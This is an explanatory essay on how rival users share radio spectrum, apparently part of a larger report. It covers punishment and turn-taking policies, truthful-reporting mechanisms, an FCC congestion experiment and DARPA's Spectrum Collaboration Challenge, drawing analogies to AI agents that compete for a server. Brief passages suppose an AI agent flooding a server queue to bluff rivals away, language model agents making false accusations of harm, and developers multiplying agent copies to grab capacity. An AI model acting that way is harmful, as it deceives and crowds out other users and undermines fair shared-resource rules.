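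Every user computes the same index of how urgently each user is due a turn, and the user with the highest index transmits. After a quiet slot, the index of the user that just transmitted usually falls and the others' indices rise. After a distress signal, that user's index stays high and the others' indices fall, because one of the others may have transmitted out of turn.

An example with invented numbers shows why this deters cheating. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10%, and a user that is supposed to wait gains 1 point after a quiet slot and loses 9 after a distress signal. If it waits, its expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If it transmits out of turn and raises the chance of a distress signal to 60%, its expected change is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 9 = −5. The actual policy scales these adjustments so that the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from transmitting out of turn.

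False alarms still happen, but they only move turns between users, and the channel stays in use. Xiao and van der Schaar prove that the policy can reach Pareto-efficient allocations even though users receive only a noisy yes-or-no signal. In their simulations, it beat punish-and-forgive at false-alarm rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, even when they used the best punishment length for the latter. Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 10% to 50% hardly changed the policy's average throughput.

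However, the policy needs patient users. In the simulations, the required discount factor was between about 0.92 and 0.96, far above the 0.17 in the example with perfect observation, although the two models also differ in other ways. The policy also fails when interference is weak, where cheating is again hardest to deter, but the server can detect that case and let everyone transmit at constant power. A harder problem is that the proofs assume users truthfully report their own best achievable rates during set-up.

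### Bluffing a newcomer out of the band

Private information can be very valuable to its holder. Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith (2007), in *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games*, studied users that don't know how strongly they interfere with others. In a Bayesian game, players act on probabilities about such facts and revise them as they see what others do.

If two users choose at the same time, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule is to spread their power evenly, however strong the interference. They have no way to decide who would take which half of a split.

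The bluff appears when one user owns the band and a newcomer repeatedly considers entering. Entering uses some of the newcomer's power. If it enters, the owner either shares, by keeping to one of two channels, or spreads over both, and the newcomer's best reply is to do the same. The owner prefers to spread if it suffers little interference and to share if it suffers more. The newcomer can't tell which the owner prefers, because it doesn't know how strongly its own signal reaches the owner's receiver.

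The figures from the worked example fit this model. The owner gets 6.66 alone, 3.83 if both share and 2.28 if both spread, so in a single round it would respond to entry by sharing. Over two rounds, sharing twice gives the owner about 7.7. If spreading in the first round keeps the newcomer out of the second, the owner gets 2.28 + 6.66, or about 8.9.

Suppose the newcomer receives interference with a gain of 1 and values the power it would spend at 2. It gains 1.83 if the owner shares and loses 1.01 if the owner spreads, so in a single round it enters unless it puts the chance of a truly aggressive owner above 0.64. In the equilibrium that Adlakha and colleagues construct, this threshold drops to 0.64ᵗ when t rounds remain, because the owner has more reason to bluff when more rounds are left. A newcomer that puts the chance at 0.1 does not enter until round 96 of 100. If it had known that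 the owner was not truly aggressive, it would have entered every round and the owner would have shared every time.

Adlakha and colleagues conclude that the outcome can be highly inefficient, because a longer game adds more rounds in which the newcomer stays out. The size of the loss depends on the standard used. In this example, the two users' combined rate falls from about 7.7 to 6.7, and in the paper's model it can never fall by more than 1 per round. The total in this example rises once the newcomer's power savings are included. But by proportional fairness or max-min fairness, the result is as bad as possible, because one user gets nothing.

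The newcomer in this model remembers every past round but considers only the current one. A newcomer that cared about later rounds might enter early to test the owner. The bluff also works only if the newcomer doesn't know how much interference the owner suffers, so a trusted measurement at the owner's receiver would end it. An AI agent established on a server could bluff the same way by flooding the queue whenever a competitor's agent first appears. To recognize the bluff, the competitor would need to know how much the flooding hurt the first agent's own work.

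### Making true reports pay

Wu and colleagues dealt with users that lie about their circumstances. In their game, rival radios share an unlicensed band without a central authority. Before each slot, every user reports how good its channel is, and the user with the best channel transmits. This uses the band well, but it gives every user a reason to exaggerate. Punish-and-forgive deals with users that transmit out of turn. The user holding the slot pauses at secret moments to listen and raises an alert if it hears anyone. False reports need a different remedy, and the paper offers one for each of two sharing rules.

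Under the rule that gives the slot to the strongest signal, users pay for high claims. Suppose two users each have a channel that supports a rate of 2 or 6 with equal probability, and a coin toss settles ties. Claiming 6 instead of 2 raises a user's chance of getting the slot from 25% to 75%. For a user whose true rate is 2, this is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so without payments that user will lie.

The mechanism charges each user for the average loss its claim causes the other user. A claim of 2 leaves the other user an expected rate of 3.5, and a claim of 6 leaves 1.5, so the charge for claiming 6 is 2. A user whose true rate is 2 would now gain 1 by claiming 6 but pay 2, so it does better by telling the truth. A user whose true rate is 6 gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 by claiming 6 and pays 2, so it still reports truthfully.

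The payments go from users with high claims to users with low ones and always sum to zero. Wu prefers this to the better-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which also rewards honesty but may require users to pay an outsider, contrary to the idea of an unlicensed band. The scheme needs a currency that users value on the same scale as data. Honesty is a user's best choice only if the others are honest, so the proof does not rule out a group that lies together. Every user must also know how often each rate occurs. Engineers can estimate this for radio channels, but a developer is unlikely to have comparable figures for how urgently a rival's agent needs a server.

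The other rule needs no money. It gives the slot to the user whose channel is best relative to its own average, so K honest users each get 1/K of the slots in the long run. The users record who gets each slot and punish anyone whose share exceeds 1/K by more than a margin, which can shrink as the record grows. With four users and a margin of two standard deviations, a user can take up to 33.7% of the first 100 slots without being punished, but only 25.9% of the first 10,000.

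This check works because honest users would all end up with the same share. It can't distinguish a liar from an honest user that needs more. The scheme by Teng and colleagues handles such a user better because it keeps a running balance of loans.

### What a real system has to provide

A shrinking margin restrains a user only if it keeps the same name. In the example with four users, one that returned under a new name every 100 slots could take a third of the channel indefinitely instead of a quarter. A company that runs several copies at once can take more than its share without lying. Both the turn-taking policy and the usage check therefore need persistent identities that are hard to multiply. Persistent identities also help the bluffer, because an owner can build a reputation for aggression only if newcomers recognise it.

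Evidence of harm must also be hard to forge, especially when the accuser gains from the penalty. Under punish-and-forgive, a false alert hurts the user that raises it, since it also loses data while everyone spreads. Under the turn-taking policy, a distress signal benefits the user whose turn it was, so that user has a reason to fake one. Xiao and van der Schaar avoid this by having the server do the measuring. A penalty that compensates the victim therefore wastes less but needs a more trustworthy source of evidence. This matters more for language model agents, which can make a false accusation by writing one sentence. SC2 faced a related problem and had to check what teams reported about their spectrum use.

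Developers need to agree on when a temporary punishment ends. If A's developer sets the punishment at five rounds and B's developer sets it at six, A returns to its own half while B is still spreading. The detector registers a new breach, and the punishment starts again.

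## A laboratory experiment on congestion rules

Economists working for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had people act as spectrum users under several sharing rules and compared the results with game theory's predictions. *Enhancing Spectrum's Value Through Market-informed Congestion Etiquettes* (Bykowsky, Carter and colleagues, 2008) reports average efficiencies of 42% for the kind of rule that most unlicensed equipment follows and 70% for a rule that uses information about the users. It is a staff working paper and doesn't necessarily represent the commission's views.

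### A free band and a paid alternative

Each of eight users chooses a paid service, which costs 130 and never gets congested, a free band with a capacity of 100 units, or neither. Each user needs a fixed amount of capacity and has a congestion limit, the total demand on the free band above which the band becomes worthless to that user. The limit is low for a video stream and high for e-mail. This is the first of two sets of values:

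| User | Value of service | Units needed | Congestion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 24 | 60 |
| 2 | 125 | 25 | 60 |
| 3 | 170 | 17 | 60 |
| 4 | 112 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 126 | 18 | 80 |
| 6 | 55 | 11 | 80 |
| 7 | 85 | 17 | 80 |
| 8 | 91 | 13 | 80 |

Only users 1 and 3 value the service at more than 130. In the best arrangement, those two pay, users 4, 5, 6 and 8 share the free band, and users 2 and 7 go without. Demand on the free band is then 58 units, and the service is worth 770 in total.

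This arrangement is not an equilibrium, because user 7 can gain 85 by joining the free band. Total demand would then rise to only 75, which user 7 can tolerate, but user 4 tolerates no more than 60 and would lose 112. Economists call this kind of overuse the tragedy of the commons, in which each user ignores the cost it imposes on the others.

The game has 18 equilibria, with total values from 386 to 743. Bykowsky and colleagues expect the one with the lowest total. A user who can't afford the paid service loses nothing by trying the free band and might gain if others stay away. If all six such users try it, demand reaches 100 and none of them gets any value. Only the two subscribers benefit, and the total is 386, or 50.1% of the maximum possible.

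### How the rules allot capacity

The existing etiquette, which the paper calls "fairness", admits everyone who chooses the free band. They all get full value if total demand is at most 60 units. Between 60 and 80, only the tolerant users do, and above 80 nobody does. The second rule, "pay to connect", also admits everyone but charges a small non-refundable fee to give users who expect a crowded band a reason to stay out.

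The other rules turn some users away. The abstract credits the 70% result to an "Informed Greedy Algorithm", a name that appears nowhere else in the paper. The figure matches a rule that the results call informed randomization, which works as follows:

1. Users who choose the free band report their congestion limits to a system manager, most likely a hardware device.
2. The manager puts these users in random order.
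3. It admits the first user if that user's demand is within the user's own limit.
4. It admits each later user only if total demand would stay within the lowest limit among that user and those already admitted. Otherwise it passes over that user and tries the next.

Suppose all eight users choose the free band and the random order is 5, 8, 1, 2, 4, 3, 7, 6. Users 5 and 8 bring demand to 31. User 1 brings it to 55 and lowers the ceiling from 80 to 60. Each remaining user would push demand above 60, so the manager admits nobody else. The three admitted users get a total value of 433. With a fixed ceiling of 80, the manager would also admit user 2. Demand would reach 80, users 1 and 2 would get nothing, and the total would be 217, or zero under the fairness rule.

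The procedure is "greedy" because it takes whatever fits at each step and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Two other rules use the same procedure but rank users by what they bid, either in total or per unit of capacity. Under the total-bid rule, everyone admitted pays the highest rejected bid. The last rule, "full optimization", compares all possible combinations of users and picks the one whose bids add up to the most.

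### What the subjects did

Eight subjects each played one of the users. They saw their own value, demand and congestion limit on a screen, then chose a service and, where the rule required it, entered a bid. The paper doesn't say who the subjects were, how the researchers recruited them or whether they earned money for good results.

Efficiency is the total value that users and service providers obtained, divided by the maximum possible. Payments count as a gain to the provider, so they don't reduce efficiency. Users' surplus is the value users received minus what they paid. The table shows averages, with the equilibrium prediction for efficiency in brackets where the paper gives one. In the second set of values, five of the eight users can afford the paid service.

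| Rule | Efficiency, first set | Efficiency, second set | Users' surplus, first set | Users' surplus, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 42% (50.1%) | 57% (91.4%) | 120 | 260 |
| Pay to connect | 52% (96.5%) | 74% (91.4%) | 62 | 260 |
| Informed randomization | 70% (72.8%) | 63% (54.7%) | 390 | 470 |
| Total bids | 72% (66.5%) | 68% (76.9%) | 250 | 280 |
| Bids per unit | 66% | 74% | 270 | 340 |
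| Full optimization | 75% | 73% | 210 | 300 |

The headline comparison of 42% with 70% comes from the first set. In the second set, the same two rules were 6 points apart. Each average is based on 18 to 33 observations, apparently rounds of play, and the paper gives no standard deviations or significance tests. If the same people played many rounds, the observations also aren't independent. A difference of two or three points between rules therefore means little, but fairness came last in both sets.

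Under the fairness rule, subjects in the first set did worse than they would have in even the worst equilibrium. The averages imply about 1.6 subscribers per round instead of the predicted two, so users 1 and 3 probably sometimes risked using the free band. In the second set, the predicted equilibrium fills the free band to exactly 80 units, so one extra user ruins the service for everyone on it.

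Pay to connect fell furthest short of its prediction. It reaches 96.5% only if users 2 and 4 work out that the band will be too crowded for them and stay away. Under informed randomization, users don't have to make this judgment because the manager turns them away, and the results came closer to the theory. This is a reason for caution about any norm that works only if each agent correctly guesses what strangers will do.

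### Which information helped

Informed randomization uses congestion limits but not how much users value the service. Averaged over the two sets, efficiency rose from about 50% under fairness to 67% under informed randomization, 70% under either of the simpler bidding rules and 74% under full optimization. Informed randomization therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the total improvement without requiring users to state a value.

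Congestion limits help because they stop the manager from admitting users to a service that is useless to them, or from letting a newcomer spoil the service for someone already admitted. Information about values helps the manager choose whom to admit. User 2 needs 25 units for a service worth 125, while users 6 and 8 together need 24 units for services worth 146. A lottery may admit user 2 and shut out the other two. Ranking by total bid can lead to the same mistake, since 125 is more than the 55 or 91 that the other services are worth individually, but full optimization compares the combinations. Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey (2010), in *Efficiency gains from using a market approach to spectrum management*, likewise conclude that assigning spectrum by users' bandwidth needs and tolerance for delay removes much of the inefficiency and that bidding can add to the gain.

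The experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing congestion limits from the benefit of turning people away at all. Separating them would have required testing subjects under a lottery with a fixed ceiling, which the paper analyses but the experiment didn't include.

### When a better free service makes things worse

A better-run free band also attracts users who would otherwise pay. User 3 gains 40 by subscribing, so user 3 does better in a lottery that offers more than a 24% chance of service worth 170. In the predicted equilibrium, user 3 switches to the free band and takes up space that others need.

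The effect is larger with total bids. Users 1 and 3 can enter the free band with bids of 130 and win. They pay 125 each, the highest rejected bid, and save 5 compared with the subscription. The auction admits only user 5 alongside them, for a total value of 512. If users 1 and 3 had kept their subscriptions, it would have admitted users 2, 4 and 5, for a total of 749.

*Modeling the Efficiency of Spectrum Designated to Licensed Service and Unlicensed Operations* (Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey, 2008) calculates how the predictions change with the number of users who can afford the paid service. The last row is an average over 100 random cases with six users each.

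| Users who can afford the paid service | Fairness | Pay to connect | Informed randomization | Total bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 8 | 0% | 84.8% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 2 of 8 | 50.1% | 96.5% | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| 5 of 8 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 54.7% | 76.9% |
| All 8 | 100% | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Random cases | 83.4% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |

Informed randomization does worse than the existing etiquette in the random cases, so the values behind the 42% and 70% figures were favourable to informed randomization. However, the random cases average over all equilibria, while the other rows exclude equilibria in which some users needlessly stay away. Rationing helps most when users have no alternative, as with AI agents that all depend on one server. Agents whose developers can buy private capacity are closer to the lower rows.

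### Would users report truthfully?

In the model, no user gains by misreporting its congestion limit. A user that overstates its limit may get into a band that is too crowded for it to use. Understating the limit doesn't help either, because quality doesn't improve when congestion falls below the user's true limit.

The second half of that argument depends on a simplification. On real networks, speed declines as the load grows, and Bykowsky and colleagues themselves put the speed at about half the maximum when demand is 90% of capacity. So a user at the front of the order could claim a very low limit to keep others out and get a faster connection. The experiment could not reveal this behaviour, because the software allotted capacity as if every subject had reported truthfully.

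The authors acknowledge that users may bid less than their true value to lower the price, but they don't compare the subjects' bids with their assigned values. Unlike the payment scheme of Wu and colleagues, their design doesn't charge users for the harm their claims cause.

A related experiment suggests that people do underbid for a shared resource when others can pay for it. In *A Market-based Approach to Establishing Licensing Rules* (Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey, 2008), paid subjects played firms bidding on whether blocks of spectrum should be licensed or open to all. Firms that wanted open spectrum pooled their bids, and all of them benefited if they won. In one auction, a subject bid 10 for a block worth 60 to them, paid 7.69 and kept the difference. Only 4 of the 34 auctions produced the efficient outcome, which was two open blocks. Rival developers bidding together for a shared server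 would have the same reason to let others pay.

### Would rival manufacturers adopt the rule?

The subjects could not disobey the etiquette because the software enforced it, but a manufacturer could build a device that transmits even after the manager has denied it access. In the worked example, the manager admits users 5, 8 and 1. If user 7's device transmits anyway, total demand rises from 55 to 72. User 1 loses 216, but user 7 gains 85, so the maker of user 7's device has a better product to sell. The paper includes no detection or punishment to prevent this, and it does not model a repeated game between manufacturers.

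The rule also needs a manager that every device reports to, so it is closer to a referee than to an etiquette like listening before talking. CommLawBlog's *FCC Economists Ponder Unlicensed Spectrum* (2008), a telecommunications lawyer's commentary, accepted the mathematics but criticized the economists for skipping the practical problem of building an etiquette that pools information from other users. It also pointed out that unlicensed spectrum was working well despite a growing number of users, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than half its value. Bykowsky and colleagues apply the 42% figure to existing equipment only on the assumption that real conditions closely resemble the experiment.

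They proposed a band that is free to all until it becomes congested and then admits only some users, such as those who pay. Public Knowledge's *Breaking the Logjam* (2022) later supported the idea, proposing real-time auctions to prevent congestion when others share the US government's spectrum. It argued that this would allow higher power and better protection from interference than unlicensed use.

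### Who gets the gains?

The paper reports the users' combined surplus but not how much each user received. In the first set, informed randomization raised this surplus by 270, from 120 to 390. Total value rose by only about 216, so roughly 54 of the users' gain came from the paid service, which lost subscribers. In the second set, the users gained 210 and total value rose by only about 67, so most of their gain came from the provider.

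In the predicted equilibrium for the first set, user 1 gains 86 under fairness, user 3 gains 40 and the other six gain nothing. With total bids, users 1 and 3 are predicted to gain 5 more each, user 5 gains 1, and the other five still gain nothing. This is no improvement by max-min fairness, even though efficiency rises from 50.1% to 66.5%. Informed randomization at least gives everyone who enters the free band a chance of being served.

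A lottery also rewards developers that run many copies of an agent. Bidding removes that advantage because every admitted agent has to pay, but it favours the developer with the most money.

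## DARPA's spectrum competition: rules, scoring and results

DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2) gave its players far more freedom than the FCC experiment, in which people chose from a short menu and software applied the sharing rule. Rival teams built radio networks that picked their own frequencies, timing and power, and DARPA made those networks share a band without human help. A network could take as much of the band as its hardware allowed, but its score usually depended on how the worst-served network fared. Thirty teams from five countries signed up in 2016, according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019). DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes over three years.

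### The forerunner of 2013 and 2014

DARPA had already run a simpler contest, the Spectrum Challenge, which began with 90 teams and ended with 18 in a final at the agency's headquarters. Every team wrote software for the same radios in a laboratory at Rutgers University. In one tournament, according to IEEE Spectrum, two teams raced to deliver 15,000 packets over a 5 MHz channel and could jam each other. In the preliminary round, the jamming was sometimes so heavy that neither team got anything through, and DARPA changed the set-up to reduce it.

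A second tournament rewarded sharing. Three teams transmitted at once, and the one that delivered the most packets won. The winner also added the runner-up's packets to its own total, which helped it in later rounds. A strong team therefore had a reason to leave room for one rival but not for both, because the third team's packets added nothing to the winner's total.

In one match, a team opened its transmission by drawing its logo in the spectrogram, the display of signal strength by frequency and time. This somehow kept the competing team's radio from starting, which surprised both teams and DARPA's organizer. A rule against deliberate jamming would not have covered the case, because the team did not know its logo could do harm.

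### Separate designs on one emulator

Each SC2 entry was a complete network, which DARPA called a collaborative intelligent radio network, or CIRN. In the later events, each network had ten radios, and up to five networks met in a match. Each team chose how its radios encoded data, divided up time and frequency, and responded to rivals. DARPA (2017) listed designs that split the spectrum by frequency or by time, hopped between frequencies, or aimed their signals in narrow beams. Radios with such different designs generally can't decode one another's transmissions.

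The matches took place on Colosseum, an emulator that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the competition. It connected 128 programmable radios by cable and altered the signal between each pair to reproduce the effects of distance, buildings and movement in a 3-D model of a real place. It could therefore test the same networks again under the same conditions, which is hard to do outdoors. It also gave each network voice, video and file traffic to deliver, and simulated incumbents such as weather radars. According to the abstracts in Johns Hopkins APL's *The DARPA SC2 Colosseum Test Bed*, the traffic was unpredictable, so no team could prepare for it exactly, and the system kept each team's software isolated from the others.

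Teams submitted their software before each event and could not adjust it during the matches. They were not complete strangers, because APL held practice matches every four to six weeks before each event and gave the teams the logs. Kurien describes a bot from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that teams could also practise against. The bot compared time and frequency slots by adding its own packet losses to half of the losses it caused its neighbours. A slot that worked perfectly for the bot but ruined a neighbour's link therefore counted as being as bad as one in which the bot lost half its own packets.

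This makes SC2 a good test of networks designed by separate teams, but an easier setting than the one AI agents face. A company that releases an agent doesn't get years to practice with its competitors' agents first. The emulator also prevented networks from copying themselves or tampering with rivals, because each had a fixed number of radios and no access to a rival's software.

### The shared message protocol

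The networks could not communicate with each other over the air, so DARPA linked them through a wired collaboration network. One radio in each network acted as a gateway to it, and all gateways used the same protocol, the CIRN Interaction Language (CIL). CIL messages used no spectrum, and interference could not block them. *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, describes CIL as a publish-subscribe system in which every message one network publishes reaches all the others.

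The networks used CIL for three main kinds of report:

- **Planned spectrum use.** Each network had to announce the blocks of time and frequency it intended to use. SC2 called such a block a "voxel". A network could give exact start and end times or the fraction of the time it would transmit. It could also add its transmission power.
- **Locations.** Each radio knew its simulated position, and networks reported where their radios were. Together with power, this let a rival work out whether two transmitters were far enough apart to use the same frequency at once.
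- **Performance.** Each network estimated its own score and told the others, so that they could see who was struggling.

Incumbents also announced which channels they used, how much interference they were receiving and whether it exceeded their limit, according to the slides *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020). Shea co-led GatorWings, the University of Florida team that won the final. Like the distress signal in Xiao and van der Schaar's model, a reading of total interference does not by itself identify the network that caused it.

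CIL had no built-in way for networks to reach an agreement. The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge's *Phase 3 SC2 CIL Project* suggests that teams could add procedures such as voting or electing a leader, and mentions that the language might define a currency for trading spectrum. At its most basic, CIL let a network announce a plan, which the others could make way for or ignore.

Two features of CIL make the prospects for a real system look better than they are. First, the teams helped to develop the language and revised it with DARPA throughout the contest, so the rivals had jointly designed their message format, though not how they would behave. Second, the wire delivered every message. Coleman and colleagues explain that it represented the fibre links between mobile phone towers. Soldiers in a street or firefighters in a forest would have no such links, so their coordination messages would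 compete with all other traffic for the same crowded spectrum.

### Checks on the reports

Before competing, a network had to pass a qualifying test that partly checked whether its announcements matched its transmissions. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the team Zylinium, lists the limits as 0.39 for "in-voxel error" and 0.17 for "out-of-voxel error". Zylinium passed with 0.17 and 0.05. The report does not define the two measures, but their names suggest that the first covers mismatches inside the announced blocks and the second covers transmissions outside them. If both are proportions, the limits allowed considerable inaccuracy.

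One test in Colosseum's *Qualification Scenarios* had only one team on the emulator. A team whose network reports accurately when alone may still have reasons to mislead rivals. Shea mentions "some" checks on whether teams reported their spectrum use and scores truthfully, but does not describe them or say what happened to a team that failed.

Reported locations could be wrong. In one match, Zylinium's software calculated that all ten radios of a rival network were at least 5 km away, which the team attributed to incorrect reports. The errors were probably accidental, because they mainly hurt the network that made them. Rivals are more likely to transmit on a network's frequencies if it appears to be far away.

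The rules also allowed teams to withhold some information. Shea notes that a network did not have to report its true score once that score was above the ensemble threshold. Every network in a match had to reach this threshold before any could earn more than the weakest. DARPA gave the networks no official scores during a match, so each had to rely on what the others reported.

### A score tied to the weakest network

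Embedded Intelligence Research explains how the competition scored networks each second. Each stream of traffic, such as a phone call or a file transfer, has a required data rate, a maximum delay and a point value. A network starts earning those points only after it has met the requirements for a set number of consecutive seconds. If it fails for one second, the count restarts. With a waiting period of ten seconds, for example, a network that failed for one second because of interference would lose eleven seconds of points for that stream.

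Adding up the points gives each network its own score for that second, sᵢ. Let m be the lowest of these scores and T the ensemble threshold. The score that counts for network i is then

- m, if m is below T;
- sᵢ, if m is at least T.

Suppose three networks share a band and the threshold is 100.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, with C struggling | 140 | 120 | 60 |
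| Score that counts | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Own score, with C at the threshold | 140 | 120 | 100 |
| Score that counts | 140 | 120 | 100 |

While C is at 60, A gains nothing by improving its own performance from 140 to 180. A's score rises by one point for every point that C gains, and jumps to 140 when C reaches 100. A should therefore be willing to give up some of its own points to help C. If lifting C to the threshold took 30 of them, A would still score 110 instead of 60.

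Once C reaches the threshold of 100, A has no reason to help it score higher. If C is at 115, A can gain by taking spectrum from C until C's score falls to 100. But if A misjudges and pushes C to 99, A's own score also drops to 99. A therefore needs to know how much C has to spare, and C may keep that information to itself.

The rule can replace the threat of retaliation that the game theory papers relied on. In the earlier example of two systems with a cross-gain of 0.25, a system that broke the split raised its own rate from 3.83 to 4.14 and cut the other's to 1.74. Under an ensemble threshold of 3, the system that cheated would score only 1.74, so it would lose by cheating even if the two never met again.

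A system would still gain from a smaller breach. By putting about 4% of its power into the other's half, it could push its neighbour's rate down to exactly 3 and raise its own to 3.91. The threshold protects only a minimum rate, so the systems can still compete for anything above it. If the threshold were 3.8, a system would gain almost nothing by trespassing. If it were 5, which the systems cannot both reach at once, the lower rate would always determine both scores, so the two would have exactly the same interest.

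Coordination would remain a problem in every case. If both systems spread over the whole band, each gets a rate of 2.28, and neither can raise the lower of the two rates by changing its behaviour alone. They have to switch to splitting the band together, and announcements over CIL can help them do so.

A shared score like this also makes every team depend on its rivals' competence. If C scores 60 because its radio is badly designed, A and B score 60 too, however much spectrum they leave free. DARPA could limit this problem by screening entrants, but an open market for AI agents has no entry test.

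### 2017: two networks manage, three struggle

For the first preliminary event, in December 2017, 26 teams submitted software and 19 qualified by showing that their networks could transmit data without interference. Each match had up to three networks of five radios each. DARPA ran 475 matches in six scenarios and gave $750,000 to each of the ten highest-scoring teams. MarmotE, from Vanderbilt University, came first.

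DARPA reported that the best teams could adapt when two networks shared the spectrum, but that sharing among three remained difficult. Paul Tilghman, who managed SC2, said this was because fewer strategies work for three different technologies at once. Matches that Kurien reviewed fit this explanation. In one, the networks reused the same frequencies in different places without trouble. In another, two networks moved to avoid each other as interference increased, but both interfered with the third.

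### 2018: a test against fixed slices

For the second event, in December 2018, DARPA raised the limit to five networks of ten radios each. Fifteen teams took part in about 400 matches. According to *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018), they had to carry voice and data for soldiers accompanied by drones, protect a satellite ground station, serve a crowded outdoor mall and connect wildfire crews with air tankers. A further scenario, with increasingly sophisticated jammers, surprised the teams, which had submitted their final code weeks before.

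These rounds cut the field from fifteen to twelve and then to eight. The last eight took the test that mattered most to DARPA, which compared free sharing with the traditional method of giving each user a fixed frequency range:

1. DARPA put the team's network in a match with four others and gave each network its own 5 MHz slice. The results served as the baseline.
2. DARPA then removed the boundaries, and all five networks could use the whole band.
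3. The team passed if its own network did better than its baseline and the other four also did better than theirs.

Six teams passed and received $750,000 each: Zylinium, MarmotE, Sprite, Erebus, GatorWings and SCATTER. DARPA (2018) presented this as the first time that autonomous collaboration had outperformed the status quo. The result is more impressive than an improvement in total traffic, because the condition on the four partners meant that no team could pass by gaining at a neighbour's expense. All five networks gained, so the fixed slices had not been Pareto-efficient by each network's own measure.

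It is less clear how reliably the networks could do this. Hill reports that each team had five attempts, and apparently one success was enough. If each attempt had a one in four chance of success, independent of the others, a team would succeed at least once 76% of the time. About six of the eight teams would then pass, which is what happened. DARPA's announcement does not give the number of failed attempts or the size of the improvements, so a gain of 1% for one of the partners could have counted.

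Fixed equal slices are also a modest baseline when demand varies. In the example by Guo and colleagues, two operators that simply lent each other unused spectrum did 50% better than with fixed halves. A human planner who knew the traffic in advance might have given the networks unequal slices. Beating the baseline shows that separately built networks can find and use some of the capacity that fixed slices waste, but not how close they came to the best possible division.

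### 2019: the final

All fifteen teams could continue, and a play-in round reduced them to ten for the final on 23 October 2019, at a mobile industry conference in Los Angeles. The organizers moved Colosseum there from Maryland. Each of the first five rounds used one scenario, and the two lowest-scoring teams then played each other to decide which would leave.

| Scenario | Situation | Main difficulty |
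|---|---|---|
| Alleys of Austin | Squads of soldiers sweep a city | Voice traffic comes first, then growing amounts of video and files |
| Disaster relief | Agencies work across a city with improvised communications | Networks have to reuse frequencies in different places |
| Wildfire | Crews fight a fire on the ground and from the air | Traffic for the aerial firefighters takes priority |
| Shopping area | Networks serve as Wi-Fi hot spots | Demand surges at different shops |
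| Trash compactor | Traffic stays steady while the band shrinks | The band narrows from 20 MHz to 10 and then 5 |

The last five teams competed in a sixth round, which repeated the scenarios with new obstacles such as incumbents sensitive to interference. This round awarded points by rank, which weakened the incentive to protect struggling networks. GatorWings beat MarmotE by one point and won $2 million (DARPA, 2019). MarmotE received $1 million and Zylinium $750,000. Andersons and Erebus finished fourth and fifth.

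A margin this small is weak evidence of which design was better. GatorWings had come close to elimination twice that day, and MarmotE led until the last five minutes, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale*. GatorWings had finished fifth and sixth in the two earlier events.

DARPA called the final further proof that collaborating networks can beat fixed allocation. But the accounts by DARPA and by Coleman and colleagues describe no round in which the finalists had to beat a fixed-allocation baseline. The final ranked the teams against one another, so it would have produced a winner even if all ten had done worse than they would have under fixed allocation. The direct evidence for DARPA's conclusion therefore comes mainly from the 2018 test.

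### The comparison with LTE

At the end of the final, Tilghman claimed that the competitors had packed 3.5 times more wireless signals into the spectrum than fixed or coarse sharing allows and had outperformed LTE, according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*.

The report does not explain how DARPA obtained either result. A count of signals does not measure how much data they deliver, since ten voice calls may carry less than one video. The comparison with LTE would depend on how many LTE networks shared the band, whether they coordinated, and how much traffic they had to carry. LTE was also designed mainly for licensed bands in which one operator controls every base station, so it may do badly in a band shared with other operators' networks for reasons that have little to do with the merits of SC2's designs.

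The official results also cannot separate the effect of communication from the effects of better radios, sensing or the score because, as Stojadinovic and colleagues point out, teams could not switch CIL off in matches against one another.

Shea's assessment is more restrained than DARPA's. He concludes that separately built networks can manage spectrum within seconds, adapt to surges in traffic and protect incumbents with "acceptable efficiency". But he lists efficiency, security, privacy, incentives and enforcement as unfinished work. Incentives are the hardest of these to reproduce in a market. DARPA could make a team care about a struggling rival because it awarded the prizes. A mobile operator or an AI company earns its revenue from its own customers, and it may gain customers when a rival's service fails.

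## DARPA's spectrum competition: how the rival radios behaved

Several SC2 teams have described how they programmed their networks to treat rivals. The teams changed that programming when DARPA changed the scoring. In 2018, one network gave up spectrum whenever a rival was struggling. By the 2019 final, at least two of the leading teams had networks that could deliberately interfere with rivals that were doing well.

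### A network that gave away too much

The 2018 rules rewarded teams for raising the lowest result in a match, so Purdue University's team, BAM! Wireless, designed its network to do that. According to Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020), the network narrowed its channels whenever a rival reported meeting fewer traffic requirements than BAM! Wireless did. It took more spectrum or moved to another part of it only after being the worst performer for a while.

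This approach failed in the test against fixed slices. At least one rival was usually performing poorly at the start of each stage, so BAM! Wireless narrowed its channels. By the time its own performance fell and it tried to widen them again, other networks had claimed most of the band. Any of the four rivals could take the spectrum it gave up, not just the one performing poorly. In the lending scheme by Teng and colleagues, by contrast, spectrum goes to an operator that has reported high traffic.

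DARPA offered a second attempt for half the prize, and this time the team passed. The team had set a minimum channel width of 288 kHz, which its network kept however badly its rivals were doing. It had also improved how its radios coped with interference and had practised more in full-size matches, so the minimum width may not be the only reason the team passed.

### Zylinium's levels of aggression

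Zylinium, which finished third, at first let each of its radios choose channels by sensing alone. This scattered its transmissions across the band and made them hard for other teams to avoid. For the 2018 event, the team had one radio choose a short list of allowed channels for the whole network, based on sensing and on rivals' announcements. The network could then use the same amount of spectrum while leaving steadier gaps for others.

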